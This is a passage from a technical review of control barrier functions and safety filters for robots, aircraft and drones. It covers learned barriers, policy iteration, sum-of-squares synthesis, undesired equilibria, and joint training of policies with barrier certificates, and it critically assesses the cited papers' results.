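The collision rate with the barrier is less than a tenth of the rate without it in every round. However, the runs with the barrier start only in states where h is at least zero. In round 1, h describes the nominal policy, so that policy should rarely collide from those states even without a filter. Its unfiltered rate of 8.9 per cent suggests that the unfiltered runs started from the whole range of states, including dangerous ones. If so, part of the improvement comes from the choice of starting states. The rate could also be high because the waypoints varied between runs, since the network cannot predict where an aircraft is going from positions and headings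 alone.

Plots in the paper show that the unsafe region shrinks between the first and fifth rounds, but that the three-deviation margin still marks many states outside the 400-metre square as unsafe because the network has no data there. Distant aircraft can therefore trigger overrides again, as they did with the "fly straight" manoeuvre, unless the training data cover a wider area. The revised version does not report how often the filter intervened or how much it delayed the aircraft, so it is unclear whether the larger safe set made the override less intrusive.

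To make training easier, Squires and colleagues cap the margin at 50 metres, which also widens the set of admissible actions. (They print a maximum but must mean a minimum, since otherwise no state would count as unsafe.) They note that the cap leaves the safe set unchanged, but it relaxes the barrier condition far from danger. With λ = 0.5, for example, an action that reduces h from 300 to 60 would be inadmissible without the cap, because h would have to stay above 150. With the cap, h is 50 before and after, so the action is admissible. The cap never rules out an action inside the safe set, because any action that satisfies the original condition also satisfies the capped one.

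### The value function of a policy

So, Serlin and colleagues (2023), in *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function*, use the same construction in continuous time. They describe h as a value function, which gives the outcome that a policy will achieve from each state. In reinforcement learning this outcome is usually the expected return, but here it is the worst future margin. (They reverse the sign, so their safe states have values of zero or less.)

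The worst future margin is a barrier function for any policy because, as with a fallback manoeuvre, it never decreases while the system follows the policy. Hence ḣ ≥ 0, and inside the safe set the policy's action satisfies the barrier condition ḣ ≥ −α(h) for every choice of α.

Hand-made candidates often fail this test when the actuators have limits. For a vehicle that approaches a wall at p = 0, a natural choice is h = v + cp, which allows an approach speed proportional to the distance. On the boundary of this safe set, the vehicle must decelerate at c²p to stay inside. This deceleration exceeds any fixed limit when p is large enough. From this, So and colleagues conclude that the only valid choice is c = 0, which forbids all motion towards the wall.

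Other methods train a neural network by penalising it wherever it violates the barrier condition or labels a failure state as safe. A function with an empty safe set can avoid both penalties, as So and colleagues point out. Researchers therefore often add a list of states that the network must label as safe, but they have to guess which states belong on it. No barrier function can satisfy a list that is too long, and a list that is too short may leave the safe set needlessly small. A value function requires no list, because the roll-outs determine which states are safe.

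So and colleagues also avoid simulating each run to its end. They record short segments of roll-outs and train the network to satisfy

h(start) = min(worst margin in the segment, h(end)).

The network's own prediction at the end of the segment replaces the rest of the run. Any constant below every possible margin also satisfies this equation, but would label every state unsafe. Discounting the future rules out these false solutions, but the discounted function is no longer guaranteed to be a barrier function. So and colleagues therefore reduce the discounting to zero as training progresses.

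### Repeating the process

The quality of the safe set still depends on the policy. The value function of the best possible policy would give the maximal safe set. In *Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Xinyu Wang trains a network to approximate that function directly. So and colleagues instead start from whatever policy is available, filter it with its own value function, and use the filtered policy in the next round. They call this policy iteration, after the reinforcement learning method that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it.

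It is essentially the loop that Squires and colleagues use, but without the maximum. The proof again guarantees only that the safe set does not shrink, but So and colleagues give a reason to expect it to grow. Outside the safe set, the barrier condition requires h to increase, so the filter steers towards states from which the policy does better. For a vehicle on a line with limited acceleration, two rounds filled almost the entire maximal safe set. They leave open whether the process always converges.

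Policy iteration does not guarantee more admissible actions in each state. The counterexample with the single stronger push applies to the discrete-time version of the loop, and So and colleagues do not take the maximum that would keep some of the old actions admissible. A steep α reduces the problem, much as raising λ towards 1 does in discrete time. The theorem allows any α, but a steep one makes the filter act later, which leaves less room to correct for errors in a learned h.

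Because the filter's guarantee does not depend on the nominal policy, designers can also derive a barrier function from a cautious policy and use it to filter a more aggressive one. The filter may then override the aggressive policy inside the safe set, since that policy's actions no longer match the cautious policy's.

### A fighter jet and two quadcopters

So and colleagues test this kind of transfer on a simulated F-16 fighter jet with 16 state variables, far more than grid-based reachability can handle. The aircraft must stay within altitude limits while the nominal policy steers it nose-first toward the ground. In a plotted two-dimensional slice of the state space, their filter keeps the aircraft safe over a much larger region of starting states than the methods they compare it with, which include other neural barrier functions, a hand-made barrier function and a filter that plans ahead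 at every step. The paper doesn't report the regions' volumes, so the size of the difference is less clear than its direction.

The quadcopter test starts from an unsafe policy. Two quadcopters fly in a circle, and the nominal policy ignores both a moving obstacle and the requirement that they stay within communication range of each other. The obstacle can move faster than the quadcopters, which respond slowly to commands, so they must react early. Together, the quadcopters have 12 state variables.

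Two rounds of policy iteration reduced the share of sampled starting states that led to failure to nearly zero, 90 per cent below the next best method. Even a perfect filter might not reach zero, because failure may be unavoidable from some of the sampled states. When So and colleagues repeated the set-up with two real drones and a walking robot as the obstacle, the filter prevented collisions and kept the drones in range. They caution that the method needs an accurate model of the dynamics, and that the learned function carries no safety guarantee until someone verifies it.

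Both tests support the claim that policy iteration can produce a large safe set. Neither measures how much task performance the filter costs.

### Repairing a barrier made by hand

Engineers often have a barrier function that works but has too small a safe set. In *Learning a Better Control Barrier Function*, Dai, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2022) keep this function and add a correction that a network learns to predict. The training penalises low values in safe states, high values in unsafe states, and violations of the barrier condition under recorded safe actions. A further penalty can keep the correction small, so that the network does not label every state as safe.

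The nominal policy influences the result through the data, because its actions pass through a filter based on the current learned barrier during training. At regular intervals, the algorithm simulates what would happen next. If the simulation reaches an unsafe state, the algorithm records that state as training data for the network and hands control to a slower planner that respects the constraints, so the real system avoids the failure. When the system comes close to a constraint, the algorithm can also simulate the nominal policy without the filter to find more unsafe states.

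In the first test, a vehicle's speed v must stay below 3, but the hand-made barrier function limits it to 2. The learned function allows almost the whole safe range, except near the start and end of the journey, where the training data contain no speeds close to 3. The test is easy, however, because the target value for safe states is 3 − v, which is the true barrier function.

In this case, the correction enlarges both the safe set and the set of admissible actions. With the decay setting used in training, the hand-made function allows accelerations up to 5(2 − v) and the true one up to 5(3 − v). At a speed of 1, the limit rises from 5 to 10. The correction ideally adds 1 to h in every state, so the vehicle keeps the full gain when it moves to the next state. A learned correction that varied sharply between states could rule out actions that the hand-made function allowed, and the method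 does nothing to prevent this.

The second test balances a ball on a tilting beam, with limits on the beam's angle and angular velocity. The hand-made barrier function uses an angle limit of 0.5 instead of the permitted 0.75, because it is hard to find a single formula that captures both true limits. Dai and colleagues then changed the decay setting without retraining the network. All the trajectories were safe, and the faster the filter let h decay, the closer the beam came to its limits.

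### Remembering where the fallback has worked

A safe set can also grow while the system is running. *Safety on the Fly* (2024) constructs barriers from policies at runtime, and Uzun and Daş (2026), in *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion*, store parts of earlier simulations for reuse. They start with a fallback manoeuvre and a small region where it can keep the system safe forever, such as the states close to a steady hover. A state counts as safe if the manoeuvre reaches this region without failure within a fixed time T. Increasing T includes states that need longer to reach the region, but requires more computation at every step.

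Uzun and Daş resolve this by storing trajectories along which the manoeuvre succeeds. They surround points on each trajectory with small balls of states, and check that the manoeuvre carries every state in one ball into the next and eventually into the original region. Later simulations only have to reach one of the stored balls within T, because the rest of the route is already certified. To find new trajectories, the algorithm predicts where the nominal policy will take the system over the next T seconds and searches from places where the current safe set would be too small.

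In one simulation, a quadrotor must descend from height 11 to height 0 in a narrow slot, while its fallback manoeuvre returns it to a hover at height 12. With T = 5 seconds and no memory, the filter stops the descent at 8.64. Extending T to 7.5 seconds lets the quadrotor reach 5.04, and with 10 seconds it reaches the goal. With memory, it reaches the goal with T still at 5 seconds. Three additions to the safe set lower the boundary for a quadrotor at rest from 8.64 to 5.33, then to 2.36, and then to −0.49.

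The 6,229 stored balls add at most 0.5 milliseconds to each step, whereas doubling T adds 1.3 milliseconds to the median simulation time. The drawback is that additions arrive only every five seconds, and the quadrotor has to wait for each one before it can descend further.

Uzun and Daş prove that the safe set never shrinks and that the quadrotor remains safe as the set grows, but they do not prove that every action admissible in a given state stays admissible. A new ball can relax the existing constraints, but it also adds its own, which could exclude an action that the filter used to accept. In the simulation, the set is large enough after the third addition that the filter passes every nominal action through unchanged from 15 seconds onwards.

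## How is a safe set optimised so that the goal stays reachable?

A safety filter can keep a system out of the failure set forever and still prevent it from reaching its target. One remedy is to choose the safe set so that every state in it has a route to the target that stays inside the set. To prove that a policy reaches a target, control engineers use a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreasing along every trajectory. Friction similarly drains the energy of a marble rolling in a bowl until the marble rests at the bottom. The target's region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system converges to the target.

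A state can lie in both the safe set and the region of attraction and still have no safe route to the target. Sometimes no action satisfies both the barrier condition and the requirement that the Lyapunov function V decrease.

### A vehicle stuck behind an obstacle

In a simple example, a vehicle moves in the plane and its action is its velocity, so ẋ = u. Its target is the origin, and a circular obstacle of radius 1 is centred at (3, 0). The nominal policy is u = (−x₁, −kx₂), where k sets how strongly it corrects a sideways offset. Without the obstacle, this policy brings the vehicle to the target from every state.

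At the point (4, 0), directly behind the obstacle, the policy outputs (−4, 0). The filter blocks any motion into the obstacle, and the nearest admissible action is to stand still, so the vehicle stays there forever. No action can both decrease V = x₁² + x₂² and satisfy the barrier condition, because the first requires u₁ < 0 and the second requires u₁ ≥ 0.

How much this matters depends on k. Let φ be the vehicle's angle around the obstacle, measured from the stuck point. On the obstacle's edge, wherever the filter is active, the angle changes at the rate

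sin φ · (3 + (1 − k) cos φ).

With k = 1, the rate is 3 sin φ, so a vehicle slightly off-centre slides around the obstacle and reaches the target. With k = 5, the rate is negative for φ between 0 and 41 degrees, and a vehicle in that range slides back to the stuck point. If the vehicle starts at (10, 3), the strong sideways correction brings it within about 0.03 of the centre line before it reaches the obstacle, and it never gets past. In both cases, the safe set is everything outside the obstacle, which is already the maximal safe set, so it cannot be enlarged.

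### Searching for a barrier that agrees with a Lyapunov function

Wang, Han and Egerstedt (2018) avoid this conflict in *Permissive Barrier Certificates for Safe Stabilization Using Sum-of-squares* by building both requirements into the search for a barrier function h. They fix V in advance, then look for the h and policy u(x) that maximise the volume of the safe set C. V must decrease everywhere in C except at the target, the barrier condition ḣ ≥ −γh must hold throughout C for some constant γ > 0, and C must not overlap the failure set. The barrier condition keeps the system inside C, where V falls until the system reaches the target.

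Many filters that combine a Lyapunov function V with a barrier function let V rise when no action satisfies both conditions. Inside C, u(x) always satisfies both, so a filter can enforce both and choose the smallest action that does so. The guarantee does not cover a filter that enforces only the barrier condition on some other nominal policy.

The search uses sum-of-squares polynomials. A polynomial is a sum of squares if it equals p₁² + p₂² + … for some polynomials p₁, p₂ and so on, which means it is never negative. For example, x² − 2xy + 2y² equals (x − y)² + y². Testing whether a polynomial is ever negative is often intractable, but testing whether it is a sum of squares is a convex problem. The computer writes the polynomial as ZᵀQZ, where Z is a vector of terms such as 1, x and y, and searches for a symmetric matrix Q with no negative eigenvalues. This method requires the dynamics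 to be polynomial, and it can miss a valid barrier function because some polynomials are never negative but are not sums of squares.

V only has to decrease inside C. To express this, Wang and colleagues use a sum-of-squares multiplier L and require −V̇ − Lh to be a sum of squares. Inside C, both L and h are at least zero, so V̇ ≤ −Lh ≤ 0. Outside C, h is negative and the inequality allows V to increase. Convergence needs V̇ to be strictly negative away from the target, which this inequality alone does not ensure. Similar multipliers restrict the barrier condition to C and keep h from being positive in the failure set.

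The volume of C has no simple formula in terms of the coefficients of h, so Wang and colleagues write h as ZᵀQZ and instead maximise the trace of Q, the sum of its diagonal entries. For a quadratic h, the trace grows when h is higher at the origin or falls off more slowly away from it, and both changes tend to enlarge the set. The trace is a crude substitute for volume, because doubling h doubles the trace without changing the safe set.

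A further difficulty is that the conditions multiply unknowns together (L by h, and u by the gradient of h), which makes the full problem nonconvex. The algorithm gets around this by alternating between two convex problems:

1. With h fixed, find the policy and multipliers that satisfy the barrier condition with the largest margin, to leave room for the next step.
2. With the policy and multipliers fixed, find the h with the largest trace.

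It stops when the trace no longer grows, possibly at a local optimum.

### No smaller than a Lyapunov level set

The search starts from the simplest set that meets the requirements, a level set of V. This is the set of states where V(x) ≤ c, with c as large as the requirements allow. Take h = c − V. Inside the level set V is falling, so

ḣ = −V̇ ≥ 0 ≥ −γh,

and h satisfies the barrier condition. The level set is therefore one of the candidates in the search, and the candidate with the greatest volume cannot be smaller. This is all that the two lemmas in the paper prove, although its abstract claims a "strictly larger" region. They also concern the true maximum volume, whereas the algorithm maximises the trace.

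Four numerical examples show the benefit of letting the set's shape vary more freely. The first two have no actions to choose and no obstacles, so the algorithm only estimates a region of attraction. In the second, which has three state variables, the best level set is a ball, and the barrier function gives an ellipsoid with 297.4 per cent more volume. This gain measures how much the level sets' fixed shape had limited the estimate. Both estimates are still far smaller than the true region, which is infinite because the target attracts every state in both of these systems.

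The third example has three circular obstacles and the dynamics ẋ₁ = x₂ and ẋ₂ = −x₁ + u, where u is the control input. The level set must stay centred on the target, so it stops growing when it touches the first obstacle. The barrier function's ellipse can move off-centre, so it grows until it touches all three. Wang and colleagues don't report the gain, but their printed coefficients imply that the ellipse has about 4.1 times the area of the level set. In the fourth example, which has three state variables and two inputs, the coefficients imply about 3.6 times the volume.

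The third example also shows the weakness of the trace. The printed h has a safe set four times as large as that of the level set's c − V, but its trace is smaller, 0.43 against 3.86, because the two functions are on different scales.

More surprisingly, the larger set does not contain the smaller one. At the state (1.38, 1.38), V is 5.71, below the level set's limit of 5.86, so the state is in the smaller set. The printed h is −0.018 there, so the state is outside the larger set. The lost region is thin, but a system that starts in it no longer has a certified route to the target. Squires and colleagues' method can only add states, whereas maximising volume may lose some states while gaining others.

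These gains also assume that the actuators can deliver whatever action the policy requests. Wang and colleagues suggest limiting the size of the policy's coefficients, but this does not directly enforce a limit on the action. Dai and Permenter (2022), in *Convex synthesis and verification of control-Lyapunov and barrier functions with input constraints*, include action limits and do without the polynomial policy. They certify directly that some allowed action exists in each state, and test the approach on systems as complex as a quadrotor. *Verification and Synthesis of Compatible Control Lyapunov and Control Barrier Functions* (2024) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a single allowed action to satisfy both the Lyapunov and barrier requirements.

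### Training a network on a Hamilton–Jacobi equation

A neural network can represent sets that no low-degree polynomial can. In *Learning Performance-Oriented Control Barrier Functions Under Complex Safety Constraints and Limited Actuation*, Manda, Chen and Fazlyab train one to approximate the maximal safe set. They keep the volume objective but drop the target.

Their starting point is an equation from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. With ρ(x) again as the safety margin, it requires that, in every state, the smaller of these two quantities equal zero:

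ρ(x) − h(x) and max over u of [ḣ(x, u) + γh(x)].

Both quantities are then at least zero. Because the first is, h never exceeds the margin, so the safe set contains no failure state. Because the second is, some available action satisfies the barrier condition. One of the two is always exactly zero, so h is also as high as one of these limits permits.

The solution that describes the maximal safe set is the worst future margin under the best possible policy, with the margin τ seconds ahead multiplied by e^{γτ}. The multiplier gives later margins more weight, which allows h to shrink at the rate γ as the system approaches the boundary.

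Manda and colleagues train the network on states sampled outside the failure set. They penalise the square of the smaller quantity and add a second penalty wherever the barrier condition fails. The method needs the dynamics but no roll-outs or nominal policy. They subtract the network's non-negative output from a smoothed version of ρ, so the safe set excludes the failure set whatever the network learns.

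The starting point for training matters because h = 0 also solves the equation on the sampled states. That solution is useless to a filter because a flat function does not distinguish one action from another. Manda and colleagues start training from h = ρ, which they expect to favour the barrier function closest to the margin.

They test the method on an aircraft and on a double integrator, which is the vehicle on a line from the braking example. The vehicle's acceleration cannot exceed 1 in either direction. They label the aircraft "F16", but their simplified model has seven state variables, while the jet that So and colleagues simulate has 16. The table gives the average violation of the barrier condition and the safe set's volume as a share of the region outside the smoothed failure set.

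| Training method | Double integrator: violation | Double integrator: volume | Aircraft: violation | Aircraft: volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equation, barrier penalty and targeted sampling | 0.011 | 61.9% | 0.081 | 70.0% |
| Equation alone | 0.016 | 56.6% | 0.088 | 70.7% |
| Barrier penalty alone | 0.00008 | 0% | 0.0003 | 0.0008% |
| NCBF | 0.177 | 100% | 0.240 | 57.9% |
| DeepReach | 0.195 | 98.4% | 0.500 | 95.1% |

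NCBF, an earlier method, trains on counterexamples it finds at the boundary, and DeepReach learns a time-dependent version of the equation. On the double integrator, both produce sets with nearly full volume, but those sets cannot be entirely safe. A vehicle moving at speed 5 needs a distance of 12.5 to stop, and the whole range of positions is only 12 long. Failure is therefore unavoidable from many states outside the failure set, and a set that fills the region must include some of them. Training with the barrier penalty alone satisfies the condition almost perfectly, but on a set with no volume.

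Volume is therefore meaningful only alongside the violation, and no method in the table reduces the violation to zero while keeping a useful set. On the aircraft, targeted sampling and the extra penalty barely change the volume or the violation. Manda and colleagues also show one take-off in which their filter avoids the obstacles, while DeepReach collides and NCBF is overly cautious. They acknowledge that the learned set has no guarantee.

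Even maximising the safe set's volume exactly would leave out much of what matters for performance. Volume gives the same weight to a state the nominal policy never visits as to one on its usual route. It also does not determine how much the filter overrides the policy, as the two brakes showed, or whether the system can still reach its target. The stuck vehicle had the largest safe set possible and still could not reach its target.

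### Why a filter creates resting points

The vehicle behind the obstacle is at an undesired equilibrium, a state other than the target where the filtered system comes to rest. Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* that if the nominal policy always reaches its target, undesired equilibria can lie only on the boundary of the safe set. The filter must be active at such an equilibrium, since the nominal policy alone would keep the system moving. When the filter is active, the barrier condition holds with equality, so ḣ = −α(h). Since the system is at rest, ḣ = 0, so α(h) = 0 and therefore h = 0, which is the boundary.

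The system comes to rest where the nominal policy pushes it straight out of the safe set and the filter's correction cancels that push. For a given safe set, these resting points do not move if the designer chooses a different h or changes α, for example to make the filter gentler.

A stable resting point has its own region of attraction, and every trajectory that starts there gets stuck. If the point is unstable in some direction, almost every nearby trajectory moves past it. For systems with two state variables, Mestres and colleagues show that a bounded failure set produces an odd number of resting points, 2l − 1, of which l are unstable saddle points. The vehicle fits this count, with one saddle at k = 1 and one stable point between two saddles at k = 5.

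When a safe set surrounds an obstacle in the plane, there is always at least one resting point, so some trajectory never reaches the target. This also limits the method of Wang, Han and Egerstedt, which requires every state in the safe set to lead to the target under one continuous policy. Their safe set therefore cannot surround an obstacle and must leave out some states behind the obstacle, which reduces its volume.

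α does not move the resting points, but it can change how many states reach the target. In *Regions of Attraction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Stable Planar Linear Systems*, Kiss, Mestres and colleagues (2026) study nearly the simplest case, with two state variables, linear dynamics and a straight boundary. For some systems, the filter preserves convergence from every state, whatever the decay rate. For others, it creates a saddle on the boundary. If the nominal policy also makes the system oscillate, a slow decay rate (below about 0.30 in their plotted example) confines the region of attraction to the inside of a closed loop. Trajectories that start in the safe set but outside this loop spiral away from the target but remain safe.

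### Tuning the policy and the filter together

The location of a trap depends on the nominal policy as well as the safe set, so a designer can remove it without changing h. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) does this for linear systems by jointly tuning the gain of the nominal policy, the decay rate, and the weights the filter uses to measure an override in different directions.

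Changing either the gain or the weights can free the vehicle. With the original weights, it gets trapped at its stuck point when the sideways gain k exceeds 4, so lowering k from 5 to 1 frees it. If k stays at 5, giving a squared sideways override less than 0.8 times the weight of a squared forward one makes the filter push the vehicle sideways enough to get around the obstacle.

Chen and colleagues find such settings by gradient descent through simulated trajectories. They simulate the filtered system from 512 random starting states at a time and compute the squared distance to the target at the end of each run, plus a smaller penalty for distance along the way. They then adjust the parameters to reduce the average. Trapped trajectories raise this average, so training favours settings without traps. Each update must also satisfy a Lyapunov condition, which ensures that the unfiltered policy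 still reaches the target even if training stops early.

All three experiments use a vehicle like the one above, whose action is its velocity. In a disc-shaped safe set, the initial settings produced two resting points, one of them a trap, and training removed both. Around a single circular obstacle, training removed the trap and apparently left one unstable resting point, which is the best possible result in that case. With five elliptical obstacles inside a box, the initial settings produced three traps and one unstable resting point. After training, the remaining resting points were all unstable, and every sampled trajectory reached the target.

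The evidence is limited to these sampled trajectories in two dimensions. The training guarantee covers the nominal policy without its filter, so it does not rule out a trap that none of the samples revealed. Chen and colleagues also don't report how large the overrides were before and after training, and their objective does not penalise them. They show that performance with a fixed safe set can be poor or good, depending on the policy and filter settings.

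### Learning the limit on actions directly

The filter uses h only to decide which actions to allow. When a system's dynamics are linear in the action, the barrier condition is a constraint a(x)·u ≥ b(x), which splits the action space in two. In *Safety Filters for Black-Box Dynamical Systems by Learning Discriminating Hyperplanes*, Lavanakul, Choi and colleagues (2024) skip the barrier function and train a network to output a and b for each state.

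The supervised version of the method starts from a known set that some policy can keep the system inside. It samples states from the set, applies random actions to each for a short lookahead time, and labels an action safe if the system is still in the set at the end. The network learns to separate safe from unsafe actions, with a heavier penalty for accepting an unsafe action than for rejecting a safe one. The method needs recorded or simulated transitions but doesn't need a formula for the dynamics.

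The values of h inside the safe set no longer matter, because the labels depend only on the set and the lookahead time. If the safe set is replaced by a larger one that contains it, every action labelled safe keeps that label, as in the discrete-time case with λ = 1, although the trained network may still get some of them wrong. The method also works when the value function is flat. In a jet-engine example, the Hamilton–Jacobi function is zero throughout the safe set, so it does not constrain actions, but the learned limit keeps the engine inside the set.

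The lookahead time controls how early the filter acts. In tests on a simulated car with lookahead times of 0.1, 0.5 and 1, the filter acted sooner with longer times, and the car came closest to the unsafe region with the shortest. If the lookahead time is too long, the filter becomes overly conservative, and some states may have no admissible action.

When no suitable set is available, Lavanakul and colleagues learn the limit by reinforcement learning. They reward the network for each step outside the failure set, and can add a bonus to discourage limits that exclude every available action. They then use the trained filter to screen the actions of new policies while those policies learn their own tasks.

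The same filters served three tasks on a simulated cart that balances a pole and must stay within 0.5 of the centre, including one that required the cart to hold still at 0.4. Policies trained with either filter earned rewards similar to those of policies trained without constraints. The supervised filter allowed no violations, and the one trained by reinforcement learning allowed far fewer than a standard method that penalises violations during training.

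The advantage was smaller on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with 16 state variables that had to keep its torso above a minimum height. Reward was competitive with unconstrained training, but violations were about as common as with the penalty method. Lavanakul and colleagues observe that the task policy visited different states from the ones the filter had learned its limits on.

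## How are a policy and its barrier trained together?

A safety filter learned on one policy's trajectories can fail when another policy takes the system to different states, as happened with HalfCheetah. Joint training reduces this mismatch by updating both the policy and the barrier function h on data from the current policy. The barrier adapts to what the policy does, and the policy learns to satisfy the barrier condition on its own, so it should need few overrides. However, a barrier that starts out too strict can train the policy to avoid safe states.

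### One loss for two networks

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates*, set the pattern that later methods vary. They train one neural network for h and another for the policy π, and minimise the sum of four penalties. In the table, û(x) is the nominal action, x′ is the state that follows x under π, m is a small margin and η is a weight. (The formulas leave out a scaling by the length of the time step.)

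| Term | Penalty per sample | Effect on the barrier | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe start | max(0, m − h(x)) | raises h(x) | none |
| Danger | max(0, m + h(x)) | lowers h(x) | none |
| Barrier condition | max(0, m + (1 − λ)h(x) − h(x′)) | raises h(x′), lowers h(x) | moves the action towards higher h(x′) |
| Goal | η‖π(x) − û(x)‖ | none | pulls the action towards û(x) |

The safe-start term applies to the states in which runs begin, the danger term to states in the failure set, and the barrier-condition term to states where h(x) ≥ 0. Each of these three penalties is zero once its condition holds with margin m, which Qin and colleagues set to 0.01. The goal term uses η = 0.1, and its nominal action comes from a standard controller that steers toward the goal without avoiding collisions.

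Only the barrier-condition term connects the two networks. Suppose the policy moves the system from a state inside the safe set to one where h is too low. Gradient descent then simultaneously raises h at the new state, lowers h at the old one by 1 − λ times as much, and shifts the action in the direction that increases h. The first change is appropriate if the barrier was too strict, and the last if the action was too risky, but the loss doesn't distinguish between these cases.

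### How training can settle on a timid policy

This loss does not directly reward a large safe set. For example, suppose a vehicle moves along a line and its action u is its velocity, so that its position p updates as p′ = p + 0.1u. A wall stands at p = 0, every run starts at p = 2, and the nominal policy drives towards the wall. The barrier function h = p − c keeps the vehicle at least a distance c from the wall.

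The safe-start and danger terms are then zero for every c between 0.01 and 1.99. The barrier-condition term is also zero if the policy slows down in time to stop short of c. With c = 0.01 the vehicle can drive almost to the wall, and with c = 1.9 it can move by at most 0.1, but all three safety terms are zero in both cases.

The goal term is larger for the vehicle that barely moves, but the term's gradient directly changes only the policy. It can affect the barrier indirectly by pulling the policy slightly past the limit. The barrier-condition term then becomes positive, and in this example its gradient lowers c, which enlarges the safe set. If the barrier is a neural network, training can also remove the penalty by lowering h at the current state until it is negative. The term then no longer applies there, and the safe set shrinks.

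The data can then keep the learned safe set small. Qin and colleagues collect training states by running the current policy, with a 5 per cent chance of random actions. A conservative policy rarely goes beyond its barrier, so the data contain little evidence that the states there are safe.

### From eight drones to a thousand

Qin and colleagues designed their method for many agents that must reach their goals without colliding. They give each agent its own barrier function, which depends on that agent's state and the neighbours it can observe, because a single function for the whole group would need every agent's state as input. If every agent starts with h ≥ 0 and satisfies its own barrier condition, each stays at least the safe distance from its neighbours, so no two agents collide.

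How fast an agent's h changes depends on its neighbours' actions as well as its own, so Qin and colleagues describe the barrier as a contract among the agents. The network computes the same features for each neighbour and keeps only the largest value of each feature, so it can handle any number of neighbours, and their order does not affect its output.

They also bound how often the learned pair will fail on new data. Suppose that the barrier conditions hold with margin m on all z training trajectories of each of N agents. Let ε be the probability that an agent's next trajectory, drawn from the same distribution, violates one of the conditions. With probability at least 1 − δ, every agent satisfies

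ε ≤ C [ (log³z / m²) R² + log(N log(4b/m)/δ) / z ],

where C is a constant, b limits the size of the quantities in the conditions, and R measures how easily the networks could fit random noise. More data and a wider margin lower the bound, and more flexible networks raise it.

The bound applies only to trajectories from the same distribution as the training data. Each policy update changes which states the system visits, so Qin and colleagues alternate between collecting data and training until the loss settles. They argue that the remaining shift in distribution is then negligible, but leave a systematic analysis to later work. The bound also doesn't cover their test of policies trained with eight agents on up to 1,024, because those trajectories come from a different distribution.

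In that test, simulated drones, each with eight state variables, fly through a maze. When the policy's action violates the barrier condition, an optional refinement step searches for a small correction that satisfies it, much as a safety filter would. The safety rate is the average share of time that a drone spends outside the failure set.

| Drones | Safety rate, policy alone | Safety rate with refinement | Steps refined |
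|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.99% | 99.99% | 1.5% |
| 8 | 99.99% | 99.99% | 9.6% |
| 32 | 98.69% | 99.87% | 14.2% |
| 1,024 | 97.41% | 99.56% | 16.6% |

The safety rates in a tunnel differ from these by less than 0.15 percentage points. With joint training, the time under override stays below 17 per cent. Even at these safety rates, with 1,024 drones in the maze, an average of four or five are too close to something at any given moment. Without refinement, about 27 are.

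Qin and colleagues also compare average rewards. An agent earns 10 for reaching its goal and loses 1 each time it enters the failure set, so it can enter the set nine times and still finish with a positive score. With 32 agents, their method keeps both a high safety rate and a high reward in three ground-robot tasks and the two drone tasks, while the baselines do much worse. The baselines include two multi-agent reinforcement learning methods, MADDPG and PIC, with and without an added safety penalty. These two had a thousand times more training data but no access to the dynamics, whereas Qin and colleagues' method differentiates through the dynamics. Part of its advantage may therefore come from that access.

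### Imitating the filtered action

The goal term conflicts with safety whenever the nominal action is unsafe. *GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an agent that has to pass an obstacle. The learned policy is overly cautious when η is small and unsafe when η is large, so the designer has to find a value that gives good behaviour.

Their earlier method, *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control* (2023), fed the nominal action into the policy network. It used the nominal policy when the way was clear and the learned policy otherwise. This switching sometimes left agents in deadlock.

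*GCBF+* replaces û in the goal term with the filtered action under the current barrier. All four penalties can then reach zero together, so the result depends much less on η. During training, the filter solves one optimisation problem for all the agents at once. The trained policy network needs only local observations and runs without any optimisation.

Zero loss still doesn't guarantee good performance. In the example with the wall, a barrier at c = 1.9 reduces the nominal action to almost zero. A policy that copies this filtered action has zero loss even though the vehicle barely moves, and the goal term no longer pushes the policy past the limit.

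The safe-state labels in *GCBF+* push training toward a larger safe set. Zhang and colleagues simulate the current policy for a fixed time from each sampled state and label the state safe if no collision follows. At p = 1, for instance, h is −0.9, so the barrier condition makes the vehicle back away from the wall. The simulation ends without a collision and the state is labeled safe, so h(1) must be positive, which forces c below 1. The set grows in the same way when So and colleagues repeatedly refit a barrier to the filtered policy.

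*GCBF+* also extends the guarantee to groups of any size. Agents at the edge of sensing range must not affect h, so that its value does not jump when a neighbour enters that range. In Qin and colleagues' method, by contrast, a change of neighbours can make the training evaluate the barrier condition incorrectly.

Zhang and colleagues train with eight agents and test with more than 1,000. In crowded two-dimensional scenes, the success rate rises from about 20 per cent with the 2023 method to over 95 per cent. With more complex nonlinear dynamics, it rises from under 10 per cent to over 55 per cent.

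### Training without a single violation

Qin and colleagues learn about danger from samples of dangerous states, which in a real machine would mean crashes. Luo and Ma (2021), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, try to train without any, starting from a policy that is safe but earns little reward. Their algorithm, CRABS, repeats four steps:

1. Collect new data with the current policy plus random noise, without leaving the safe set.
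2. Fit a model of the dynamics to all the data so far.
3. Fit a barrier function that certifies the current policy under that model.
4. Improve the policy's reward, subject to the barrier still certifying it.

The form of the barrier makes the safe-start and danger terms unnecessary. Luo and Ma write

h(x) = 1 − log(1 + exp(q(x) − q(x_0))) − B(x),

where q is the network, x_0 is the starting state, and B is a fixed function that is close to zero in ordinary safe states and above 1 in the failure set. At the start, h is about 1 − log 2 = 0.31. In the failure set it is always negative, because the logarithm is positive. Both facts hold whatever the network learns.

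Training only has to ensure that the policy never leaves the safe set, which is the barrier condition with λ = 1. The model consists of five networks trained on the same data, and the next state that each network predicts must have h ≥ 0. The algorithm keeps 10,000 candidate states and moves them towards the states in the safe set that violate this requirement most. It then corrects h there, and step 4 corrects the policy in the same way.

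To counter the drift towards a small safe set, Luo and Ma penalise every state in which the new h is lower than the previous one. If this penalty reached zero everywhere, the new set would contain the old one. Because λ = 1, every previously admissible action would also remain admissible under the same model. The set can also grow as data accumulate, because the five predictions move closer together and more states pass the test.

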